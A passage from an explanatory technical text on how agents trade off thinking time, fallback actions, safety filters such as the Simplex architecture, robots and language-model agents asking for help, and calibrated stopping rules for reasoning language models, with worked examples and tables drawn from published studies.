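With this definition, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. This is the doubling method that makes contract algorithms interruptible, and the faster machine makes up for the time the method wastes.

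Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three rules, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment within ten seconds, an optimal program runs the first rule and then the second, and has an expected quality of 0.25. The universal program runs nothing for the one-second limit, the first rule for the two- and four-second limits, and the third rule for the eight-second limit. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so its answer is always at least as good as the optimal program's on the original machine. Its expected quality is about 0.55, only slightly below the 0.58 or so of a program designed for the faster machine and this deadline.

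The universal program still needs a rule for when to act. If a signal announces the deadline, it can act then. If the value of acting instead falls by a fixed amount each second, the designer must supply an aspiration level at which the program should stop. The guarantee is also weak if $k$ is large, because a program that needs a machine 100 times as fast to match other programs may perform very badly on its actual machine.

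### What the designer has to know

Das agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal but sees two difficulties. The designer must say which environments the agent will face and how likely each one is, and may be wrong. Even with the right probabilities, finding the best program, or proving that a given program is the best, is usually intractable. Das concludes that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer, but "the burden still exists". It is lighter for the designer, who has to solve the problem only once and can spend months on it, while the agent would have to solve it in seconds.

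Designing an agent is even harder when it has many tasks. The tasks share one memory and processor, so the best program overall may handle each task worse than a specialised program could. Das suggests that designers use the best known program and test it on problems as realistic as possible. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up the guarantee, because the best known program may be far from the best one the machine could run.

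The designer can estimate some of the missing information from data. Suppose each network in the mail sorter is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible accuracy for its running time, and the designer's estimate of its accuracy is off by at most $\epsilon_q$. Russell and Subramanian proved that the resulting program is worth at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ less than the bounded-optimal one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. Training data can meet these conditions with high probability, but only if future letters resemble past ones. Russell and Subramanian consider this assumption too restrictive in general, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it later meets. (Designers can also train the rule that decides when to think.)

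Pedro Ortega and colleagues avoid the search through programs by charging the agent for information instead of computing time. The agent begins with a default probability $p_0(a)$ of taking each act, and pays more the further it moves from that default. It chooses the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that information is cheaper. The solution makes $p(a)$ proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$. With very small $\beta$ the agent follows its default, and with very large $\beta$ it almost always takes the best act.

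The agent can avoid solving this equation by drawing an act at random from its default. It accepts the act with probability $e^{\beta(U(a) - U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects it. But the designer has to choose $\beta$ and the default. The information penalty can also be a poor measure of computation. In Savage's bet, moving from a blind guess among ten digits to certainty incurs the same penalty for the first digit of π as for the trillionth, though the trillionth takes far more computation to find.

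### The best program may still be unsafe

A bounded-optimal program is the best that its machine can run, but it may still not be good enough. In the mail-sorting example, the optimal program uses the fast network's answer for 60% of letters, and half of those answers are wrong. It uses the slow network's answer for another 20%, and a tenth of those are wrong. So it sends 32% of all letters to the wrong bin. Nobody should use a program with that error rate to sort medicines for hospital wards.

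The designer can make the program more cautious by changing the utilities. If a rejected letter is worth 0.6, the fast network is no longer useful, and the best program rejects a letter unless the slow network finishes. It rejects 60% of letters and missorts 4%. This works only because the machine has a safe act and the designer has given that act a high enough value.

Maximizing average utility over environments can also leave an agent unprotected against a rare disaster. Suppose the machine's memory has room for only one of two routines. The first adds 1 to the agent's utility in 99.9% of environments, and the second prevents a loss of 500 in the other 0.1%. On average the first is worth 0.999 and the second 0.5, so the bounded-optimal program includes the first, and the agent loses 500 in the rare environments.

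As with a monitor, the designer has to include any limit on harm in the calculation. If the mail sorter may put at most 1% of items in the wrong bin, neither network meets that limit if the machine acts on all its answers. The only acceptable program in the example rejects everything. To sort anything safely, the operator needs a more accurate network, and either a faster machine or a slower flow of mail so that the network has time to run.

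## Acting, waiting, falling back or asking for help

The mail sorter can keep its errors down only because it can reject a letter. Any agent that doubts its reasoning needs a similar option, because thinking longer may not remove the doubt. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, no amount of computation will settle which one the person meant. In other cases, the robot could settle the question, but not in time to act. In either case, it can act on what it has, wait, ask for help, or take a *fallback action*, one that its designer knows in advance is acceptably safe.

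### How sure the agent must be

Suppose an act is better than the fallback by $G$ if all goes well and worse by $H$ if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that it goes badly, the agent should act when $(1-p)G > pH$, which means

$$p < \frac{G}{G+H}$$

When the gain and the harm are equal, the agent should act whenever success is more likely than failure. If the harm is nine times the gain, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure of success. For the robot at the kerb, waiting is the fallback, so $G$ is 6 and $H$ is 1,004, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.59%.

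The threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. If the kerb were flooding and waiting were worth −200, the robot should cross even with a 20% chance of danger.

### Irreversible acts and the value of delay

Suppose a program has to free some disk space and estimates a 0.4% chance that somebody still needs a certain folder. Deleting the folder is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −1,000 if somebody does, and keeping it is worth 4. The owner will be back tomorrow and will know. Waiting for the owner instead of deleting the folder now gives the program a 0.4% chance of avoiding a loss of 1,004, so waiting is worth about 4.02 before subtracting any loss caused by the delay.

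Suppose the program can instead archive the folder, which frees the same space. The owner can restore the folder if somebody needs it, so a mistake has a value of −6 instead of −1,000. Waiting for the owner then avoids a loss of only 10, so it is worth 0.04. If a day's delay reduces the value by 1, the program should wait before deleting the folder but could archive it at once.

The owner's answer arrives on the same day in both cases, but the program can no longer use it after a deletion. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Delay has this value only if the agent will learn something in the meantime. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, for example if the disk fills up tonight and the server starts losing orders.

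In physical systems, the point of no return often comes before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer avoid a crash. If a vehicle can slow down by $a$ metres per second every second, its highest safe speed at distance $d$ from the wall is $\sqrt{2ad}$. With $a = 1$, a robot moving at 3 metres per second needs 4.5 metres to stop. At 6 metres from the wall it can still stop, but if it first spends a second deciding whether to brake, it travels 3 metres and has too little room left.

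### Asking someone who knows

Suppose the robot at the kerb can ask a human who always gives the right answer, at a cost of 3. On the 0.4% road, the robot will then cross if the road is clear and wait if it isn't, so asking is worth

$$0.996 \times 10 + 0.004 \times 4 - 3 = 6.98$$

It can also still run the camera check, which costs 0.5:

| Option | At the start | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 5.96 | −19.5 |
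| Wait | 4 | 4 |
| Ask | 6.98 | 6.82 |
| Check, then cross or wait | 7.87 | – |

At the start, running the check is the best single option. After an alarm, the robot can now ask the human instead of waiting, and asking is worth 2.82 more. The best plan is therefore to run the check, cross if there is no alarm, and ask if there is one. This plan is worth 8.16, and the robot asks on only about one road in ten.

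Without the check, asking is better than crossing when $pH$ is greater than the loss from asking, and better than waiting when $(1-p)G$ is greater than that loss. For this robot, both conditions hold on every road with a chance of danger between 0.3% and 50%.

The 8.16 plan is too risky for an operator who allows one collision in 10,000 crossings. The check misses a quarter of dangerous roads, so the robot would have a collision on one road in 1,000. To stay within the limit and still cross, it has to ask every time and accept 6.98 instead of 8.16.

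All this assumes that the human always judges the road correctly. If the human mistakes one dangerous road in ten for a clear one, independently of the check, asking after an alarm is worth only 3.89, so the robot should wait instead.

### The Simplex architecture

Waiting at the kerb is safe because the robot is standing still. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers have to give it a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

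That system uses the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, normally steers. A simple controller stands by, and a decision module chooses which one steers. In the classic version, engineers verify the simple controller and the decision module in advance.

The module relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the simple controller can keep the system within the set, and so within its safety limits, from then on. At each step, the module computes the state that the complex controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the module allows the action. Otherwise it hands control to the simple controller, which can still keep the system safe because the current state is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state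 therefore never leaves the set.

For the robot 6 metres from the wall, the simple controller just brakes. If the complex controller proposes continuing at 3 metres per second for another second, the module rejects the proposal because the robot would then be 3 metres from the wall and need 4.5 metres to stop. The robot brakes immediately instead.

The module never has to judge whether the learned controller reasoned well. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety when there is no longer good reason to rely on the learned one, so it doesn't have to be good at the task.

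Someone also has to check the monitor, and Hobbs and colleagues joke that adding monitors to check other monitors could go on forever. Supporters of Simplex end this regress by making the switching rule and the backup simple enough to verify before use.

The proof depends on knowing the recoverable set. If the designer's estimate of the set is too small, the module will interrupt needlessly, and if it is too large, the module may switch too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies knowledge of the set as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The guarantee also requires the module and the simple controller to run in every control cycle, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them.

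Needless interruptions can also defeat the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For lift doors, detecting people takes priority over avoiding interruptions, because missing a person is much worse than a false alarm.

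### Safety filters

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, show that Simplex belongs to a larger family of designs called safety filters. A safety filter has a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action, and a rule for intervening when it could not. They prove that if the fallback can keep the system safe when started from the initial state, the filtered system stays safe whatever the main controller proposes. The fallback must always remain available, but the filter might never have to use it.

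Some filters adjust an action instead of replacing it. If the main controller proposes $u_{\text{des}}$, such a filter applies the safe action closest to it:

$$u = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \text{safe actions}} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2$$

This gives smoother motion than a switch that slams on the brakes, releases them, and slams them on again.

The ideal filter would intervene only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. But the computation to find that set grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Many filters instead simulate the fallback from the state the proposed action would lead to, and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still.

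Simulation also allows the use of a fallback that nobody has verified. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup controller during operation instead of verifying it in advance. In such designs, if the backup doesn't produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed, much as a predictive controller can. Mehmood and colleagues proved that neural networks could prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s this way, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. A neural network that acts as the monitor gives no such guarantee.

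### When no fallback is safe

The theorem doesn't guarantee safety for a system that starts outside the safe set, such as the car two feet from the wall, or for one that an unexpectedly strong gust has pushed out of it. The filter can then only search for the least harmful action, which requires a measure of how bad each outcome is.

Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to enter a no-fly zone. If each danger has its own fallback, a system that deals with the most serious danger first may avoid the ground by flying into the zone. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to build and is more expensive. Some fallbacks are dangerous only at certain times. For example, the F-16 system must not pull up during aerial refuelling.

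A designer could keep the system far from any danger, but then it may do very little. Hsu and colleagues mention early self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a safe gap to merge into. Robots in crowds can similarly "freeze" if they are designed to allow for the worst possible action by every pedestrian. Less pessimistic assumptions let the robot move, but the safety guarantee then holds only if people behave as the designer assumed.

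Filters also cover only the failures their designers have described. A filter that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from carrying the wrong medicine to a patient.

### Recovering from exceptions

In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues give a robot several specialised fallbacks and let it reason about which to use. Their self-driving car has a main planner, which assumes that the road has no obstacles, and separate handlers for obstacles that stay put, stop and start, or move erratically. The car keeps a probability for each kind of exception. While conditions are probably normal, it runs the main planner for short periods. If an exception becomes likely, it suspends the planner and runs the matching handler. When the situation is unclear, it can wait or edge forward to learn more. If no handler fits, it hands control to the driver.

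A single planner for everything would be impractical. With 30 intersections and three obstacle problems of 40 states each, it would have to consider $30 \times 40^3$ states, or nearly two million. Running the processes separately avoids this.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the car in simulation on a route with 12 obstacles, three of which it could not recognise. Without any handlers, all 12 led to a collision or an endless wait. With only the driver to fall back on, the car had no incidents, but it drove itself just 51% of the time and took 750 seconds. Adding the three handlers cut the handovers from 12 to 3 and the time to 600 seconds, and the car drove itself 84% of the time. These results depend on a driver who can deal with any situation and on the car detecting that something is wrong. If it still rates normal conditions as most likely when an obstacle appears, it will keep running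 a planner that assumes an empty road.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

An agent that can ask for help needs a rule for when to do so. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans for a robot. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Because the model is often overconfident, KnowNo applies *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns these probabilities into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

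The designers first collect $N$ example scenarios and label the right option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. If the designers will accept an error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

Call this score $\hat q$. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

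For example, with 19 scenarios and an error rate of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 18th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than $\hat q$, in which case the right option is in the set. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues apply the same method to whole sequences, scoring each sequence by its worst step.

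KnowNo doesn't need accurate probabilities from the model to be reliable, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler rule, which added up the model's own probabilities, had to ask in 81% of cases to match that. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked in 86% of cases.

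In the kitchen, though, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot carries out every plan successfully and that the human always answers correctly. It is also an average over scenarios, so if a fifth of the cases are hard, a robot could meet an 85% target by being right in 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones.

The guarantee also does not distinguish a harmless error from a fire in the microwave, so the designers must choose $\epsilon$ with the worst error in mind. To guarantee an error rate of one in 10,000 with a useful threshold, they need at least 9,999 labelled scenarios. With fewer, the formula selects a position past the end of the list, and the robot must keep every option. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step scenarios. At that rate, 9,999 would take more than 37 hours.

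Later systems relax some of these assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, so the robot asks less often. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) aims for questions that are easy to answer, because a confused person may give a wrong answer.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, don't assume that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Their robot samples several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles both images and text then compares the outcomes with the instruction, always with "none of the above" as an option. If several options remain after calibration, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this method did 30% better than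 earlier ones that didn't calibrate the model. It also saves effort, because answering a question is much easier than guiding a robot's arm.

### Choosing the right kind of help

Language-model agents that work with documents and software need to make the same distinction. In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, Unlu (2026) tested this with SSTA-32, a set of 32 tasks in eight families. Each family has four tasks, each with a different correct response: answer, ask for clarification, request support such as a tool or permission, or abstain.

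In one family, the model gets a table of gross and net revenue for the first three quarters of a year. It can answer a question about net revenue in the second quarter. If the question mentions only "revenue", the model should ask whether the user means gross or net. If the user wants a figure changed in a spreadsheet that the model can't open, it should request access. If the user wants fourth-quarter revenue based only on the table, it should abstain.

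Unlu gave one leading model, which he does not name, four different sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Right response (of 32) | Answered when it should not have (of 24) | Right alternative to answering (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Choose one of the four responses | 30 | 2 | 22 |
| Choose one and state a confidence | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| Go through a checklist, then choose | 30 | 2 | 22 |

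The model never held back on a task it could complete. With ordinary instructions, it asked for clarification in only one of the eight cases that needed it. When it had to state its confidence, it no longer answered too readily, but it often abstained when asking a question or making a request would have solved the problem. A low confidence score indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify what would fix it.

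Unlu concludes that the model could already tell these cases apart and only needed to see the four categories. The third row counts against this, because the model had the same four categories and still chose the wrong alternative in ten cases. Asking for a number seems to have interfered with its choice of the right kind of help.

The high scores are also upper limits, because Unlu ran the tests in a single session that contained the right answers, and the model could have used them. When he removed the option to request support, the model inevitably got all eight tasks that called for it wrong. Removing the option to abstain was more informative, because the model could still have asked a question or requested support. Instead, it answered all eight tasks that it should have declined.

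Unlu also cites HiL-Bench, a 2026 test of whether agents know when to ask for help. Leading models completed 75% to 89% of its tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when information was missing and they had to decide when to ask for it.

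## Stopping rules for reasoning language models

Before a reasoning language model decides whether to answer a question or ask for help, it usually writes a long chain of intermediate steps, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Longer chains make answers more accurate on average, but every token takes time and money. Normally the chain ends when the model writes an end marker. A *stopping rule* can end it sooner, based on what the model has written so far.

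### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

Most stopping rules rely on provisional answers. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) obtain one by copying the unfinished chain, adding the end marker and the words "Final Answer:", and letting the model complete the text. The original chain is unchanged, so the model can continue it afterwards.

In one of their examples, the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is now 99, so the right answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these provisional answers along the way:

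| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model reached the right answer by 512 tokens and only confirmed it after that, so stopping there would have saved about half the tokens. Stopping at 256 would have given a wrong answer.

A reasoning model that produces provisional answers resembles an anytime algorithm, but the quality of its answers is harder to measure. A monitor can compare the length of a round trip with a lower bound, but it can't tell from the numbers alone that 112 is a worse answer than 109.

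A model can also be interruptible without writing any text. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a model that passes its internal state through the same layers up to eight times and can answer after each pass. It was right on 58.4% of test questions after one pass, 70.4% after three and 72.0% after eight. When only the last pass was trained, the answer after one pass was right 35.6% of the time. Early answers may therefore be poor unless the designer trains for them.

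### Signals for stopping

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides a stopping method into four parts: a schedule of checkpoints, a score for whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, a rule that turns the score into a decision, and the text that ends the chain. Methods differ most in the score.

Many stopping rules use the model's confidence, which is the average probability it gives to the tokens of its provisional answer. Others stop when successive answers agree. In the age problem, a rule that required two matching answers would stop at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's present age. A rule that required three would get the right answer, but only after 1,024 of the 1,060 tokens.

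Confidence separates right reasoning chains from wrong ones better early in a chain than late. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that confidence tends to rise even in chains that end with a wrong answer. Those chains were also about twice as long as correct ones, at over 25,000 tokens compared with 12,000. Their rule stops a chain when confidence is high, or when confidence has been low and not improving for too many steps. Early steps count for more because confidence is more informative then.

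Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, have the model score from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient when it writes a word such as "Wait", which often follows a finished solution. Stopping only at a score of 100 shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 29% to 35% and changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method also works for tasks such as programming, where a short provisional answer is hard to extract.

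Repetition can also signal when to stop. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a system in which a small second model compares each reasoning step with the previous one and flags steps that add nothing new. When a step is flagged, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a provisional answer. It stops the reasoning if confidence in that answer is above 98% and the next flagged step gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence. A fallback rule can also end long chains that keep repeating themselves.

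Some rules use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and can decide whether to stop without first requesting a provisional answer. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of one layer, but its AUROC was only 0.69 on one task and 0.73 on another. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a direction in one model's activations that affects when the model stops reasoning. Pushing the activations along this direction shortened the reasoning chains, but the method did not beat a good existing stopping rule on the balance between length and accuracy.

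### The answer now and the answer later

Stopping raises accuracy only if the answer available now is more likely to be right than the one the model would reach by continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, call the first probability the *commitment*, $\pi$, and the second the *verdict*, $\Phi$. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

$$\pi - \Phi$$

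Suppose two reasoning chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. The current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first chain and 25% likely in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second. A program that predicts only whether a chain will end correctly gives 50% for both, so its predictions can't show which one to stop.

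Watching that prediction over time doesn't help. An accurate prediction already accounts for the chance that the model will abandon a right answer as it keeps reasoning, so on average the next prediction equals the current one, as with the robot's estimate before its road check. The verdict can therefore stay at 50% while the commitment falls from 75% to 50%.

The model should also stop when further reasoning would improve accuracy too little to justify the remaining tokens. For example, suppose accuracy would be 60% if it stopped now and 63% if it finished reasoning. If the remaining tokens are worth using only for a gain of at least 5 points, it should stop now.

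Researchers have often reported that accuracy falls in very long chains. This can happen even if long reasoning does no harm, because the chains still running at 4,000 tokens are only some of those that were running at 2,000. Suppose four chains are running at 2,000 tokens and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of those three finish before 4,000 tokens, only one of the two chains still running has the right answer. Accuracy among running chains is then 50%, although no answer has changed.

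Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if a chain's answer at $T$ tokens is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be the length at which the chain ends. Between $T$ and a later point $T'$, accuracy among running chains changes by

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{answers changing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{chains finishing}}$$

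In a test of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changed answers raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished chains, which were more often correct, lowered it by 16.8. The chains still running improved on average in all eleven tests, which covered six models, though in the test with the longest chains the improvement was within the margin of error.

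One experiment directly measured the harm from continuing, using 379 points at which the small model had a right answer. The points were chosen without looking at how the chain ended, and four new continuations were run from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. This is the worst case for continuing, because every starting answer was right and accuracy could only fall, whereas a real stopping rule has to be applied without knowing which answers are right.

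Zhou and colleagues also calculated what an ideal rule could achieve if it knew the right answers and stopped each chain at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the small model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with 39% fewer tokens. Each gain came from two chains, out of 110 for the small model and 80 for the larger one. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the small model improved accuracy while saving tokens. On this evidence, early stopping is useful mainly for saving tokens.

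*The Halt Vector* reports much greater harm from late reasoning in the same 7-billion-parameter model. Late reasoning reversed a right answer on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on 5.1%, so stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. The two studies pick that moment differently, but this probably explains little of the gap. Zhou and colleagues checked for right answers every 512 tokens and could have missed some that appeared briefly in between, but when they checked twice as often, the number of chains that lost a right answer rose only from 5 to 7 out of 240.

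A rule based only on the current answer can also go wrong when the model makes a temporary mistake. At 90 of the points where the small model had a right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when it kept reasoning, almost the same as without the sentence (94.4%). Their experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

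### How often stopping rules choose a wrong answer

Min and colleagues applied two common stopping rules to full reasoning chains from five models on five benchmarks and recorded where each rule would first have stopped. One rule required 95% confidence, and the other required three matching answers in a row. The answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases under the confidence rule and 64% under the agreement rule.

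Not all of these errors came from stopping too soon. The full chain would have corrected about 42% of the confidence rule's wrong answers and 55% of the agreement rule's. The outcomes per 100 first exits are therefore roughly:

| Answer at the first exit | Confidence rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 36 |
| Wrong, and full reasoning is also wrong | 25 | 29 |
| Wrong, but full reasoning is right | 19 | 35 |

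These rates are compatible with the 3.6-point loss that Zhou and colleagues measured. They started from right answers and found that continuing seldom spoils them, whereas Min and colleagues started from the points where the rules actually stop, where many answers were wrong. If continuing spoiled 3.6% of right answers, it would lose about 2 of the confidence rule's 56 right answers and correct 19 wrong ones. This comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that stopping too early under these rules does far more harm than continuing too long under full reasoning.

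Min and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, setting confidence from 93% to 97% and requiring up to eight matching answers, but no setting was both safe and efficient on the two difficult benchmarks they used.

PUMA did better by waiting for signs of repetition. It saved 26.2% of tokens on average with no loss of average accuracy. Removing the repetition check for one 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. With PUMA, that model's average accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 58.0% with full reasoning. But the whole gain came from two sets of 30 competition problems, each given the same weight in the average as much larger benchmarks. Accuracy was unchanged or slightly lower on the other three benchmarks.

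A cautious stopping rule can end reasoning early while rarely preventing the correction of a wrong answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a system ended 369 of 768 chains early and cut average time by 34%. It stopped on a wrong answer in 25 chains, and continuing would have corrected only two of those answers.

### Testing a rule before using it

An operator who wants to limit the harm from early stopping can test each stopping rule on questions with known answers. Dong and colleagues do this with a statistical method called *Learn-then-Test*. They measure a rule's *lost-correct risk*, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when the rule is applied. Keeping this risk below 5% ensures that accuracy falls by at most 5 percentage points.

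The method has five steps:

1. Collect labelled questions, let the model reason to the end on each, and record its provisional answers along the way.
2. List the candidate rules from most cautious to least cautious before looking at the results.
3. Count how many of the $n$ questions the first rule loses. If it loses $k$, calculate how likely it would be to lose so few if its true risk were at the limit $\alpha$:

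$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

4. If $p$ is at most 5%, certify the rule and test the next one. Stop at the first rule that fails.
5. Use the certified rule with the lowest cost, or full reasoning if no certified rule is cheaper.

For example, suppose an operator has 100 questions and a risk limit of 5%, and the candidate rules are fixed budgets that cut every chain at the same length:

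| Budget (tokens) | Questions lost | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.006 | certified |
| 2,048 | 1 | 0.037 | certified |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.118 | fails |
| 512 | – | – | not tested |

The operator should use the 2,048-token budget. The 1,024-token budget lost only 2% of the questions, but a budget with a true risk of 5% would do that well almost 12% of the time.

Because the order is fixed, trying more rules doesn't raise the risk of certifying an unsafe one by luck. To certify any unsafe rule, the operator must first certify the earliest unsafe one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So with 95% confidence every certified rule meets the limit, as long as future questions come from the same source as the test questions.

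Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets with a learned rule. At up to 14 checkpoints, their learned rule combines eight features, including the length of the chain, the model's confidence, the agreement between answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". They trained it to predict whether stopping would lose the question. At a 5% limit, neither approach was better everywhere:

| Tokens saved with Qwen3-32B | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
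|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

Across the 15 combinations of model and task, fixed budgets saved an average of 20.5% and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence, did worse than a fixed budget in 13 of the 15. To meet the limit, they needed such strict thresholds that they stopped few chains early.

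The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro partly because of how the risk is defined. Stopping early adds risk only on questions that full reasoning gets right, so there is no risk in cutting the reasoning short on questions it gets wrong. Those questions made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro, depending on the model, and a fixed budget shortens the reasoning on every one whose chain runs past the budget.

### When the questions change

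The guarantee no longer applies when the questions come from a different source. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark and used them on another with the same model. Fixed budgets broke the 5% limit on 18 of the 44 pairs of benchmarks, with a worst loss of 50.8% of all questions. The learned rule also broke the limit on 18 pairs, with a worst loss of 45.0%.

Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer chains. Rules that Dong and colleagues certified for Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. When the new task needed shorter chains, the rules usually met the limit but saved fewer tokens than they could have. The learned rule responded to features of each chain, but it was no more reliable than a fixed budget on a new task.

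Repeating the test with questions from the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairs. The test requires at least 59 labelled questions, because with fewer, $p$ is above 5% even for a rule that loses none. The operator also has to notice that the questions have changed. Ordinary use doesn't reveal lost questions, because the model never finishes the chains that would have produced the right answers. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labelled sample.

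### Letting the model give up

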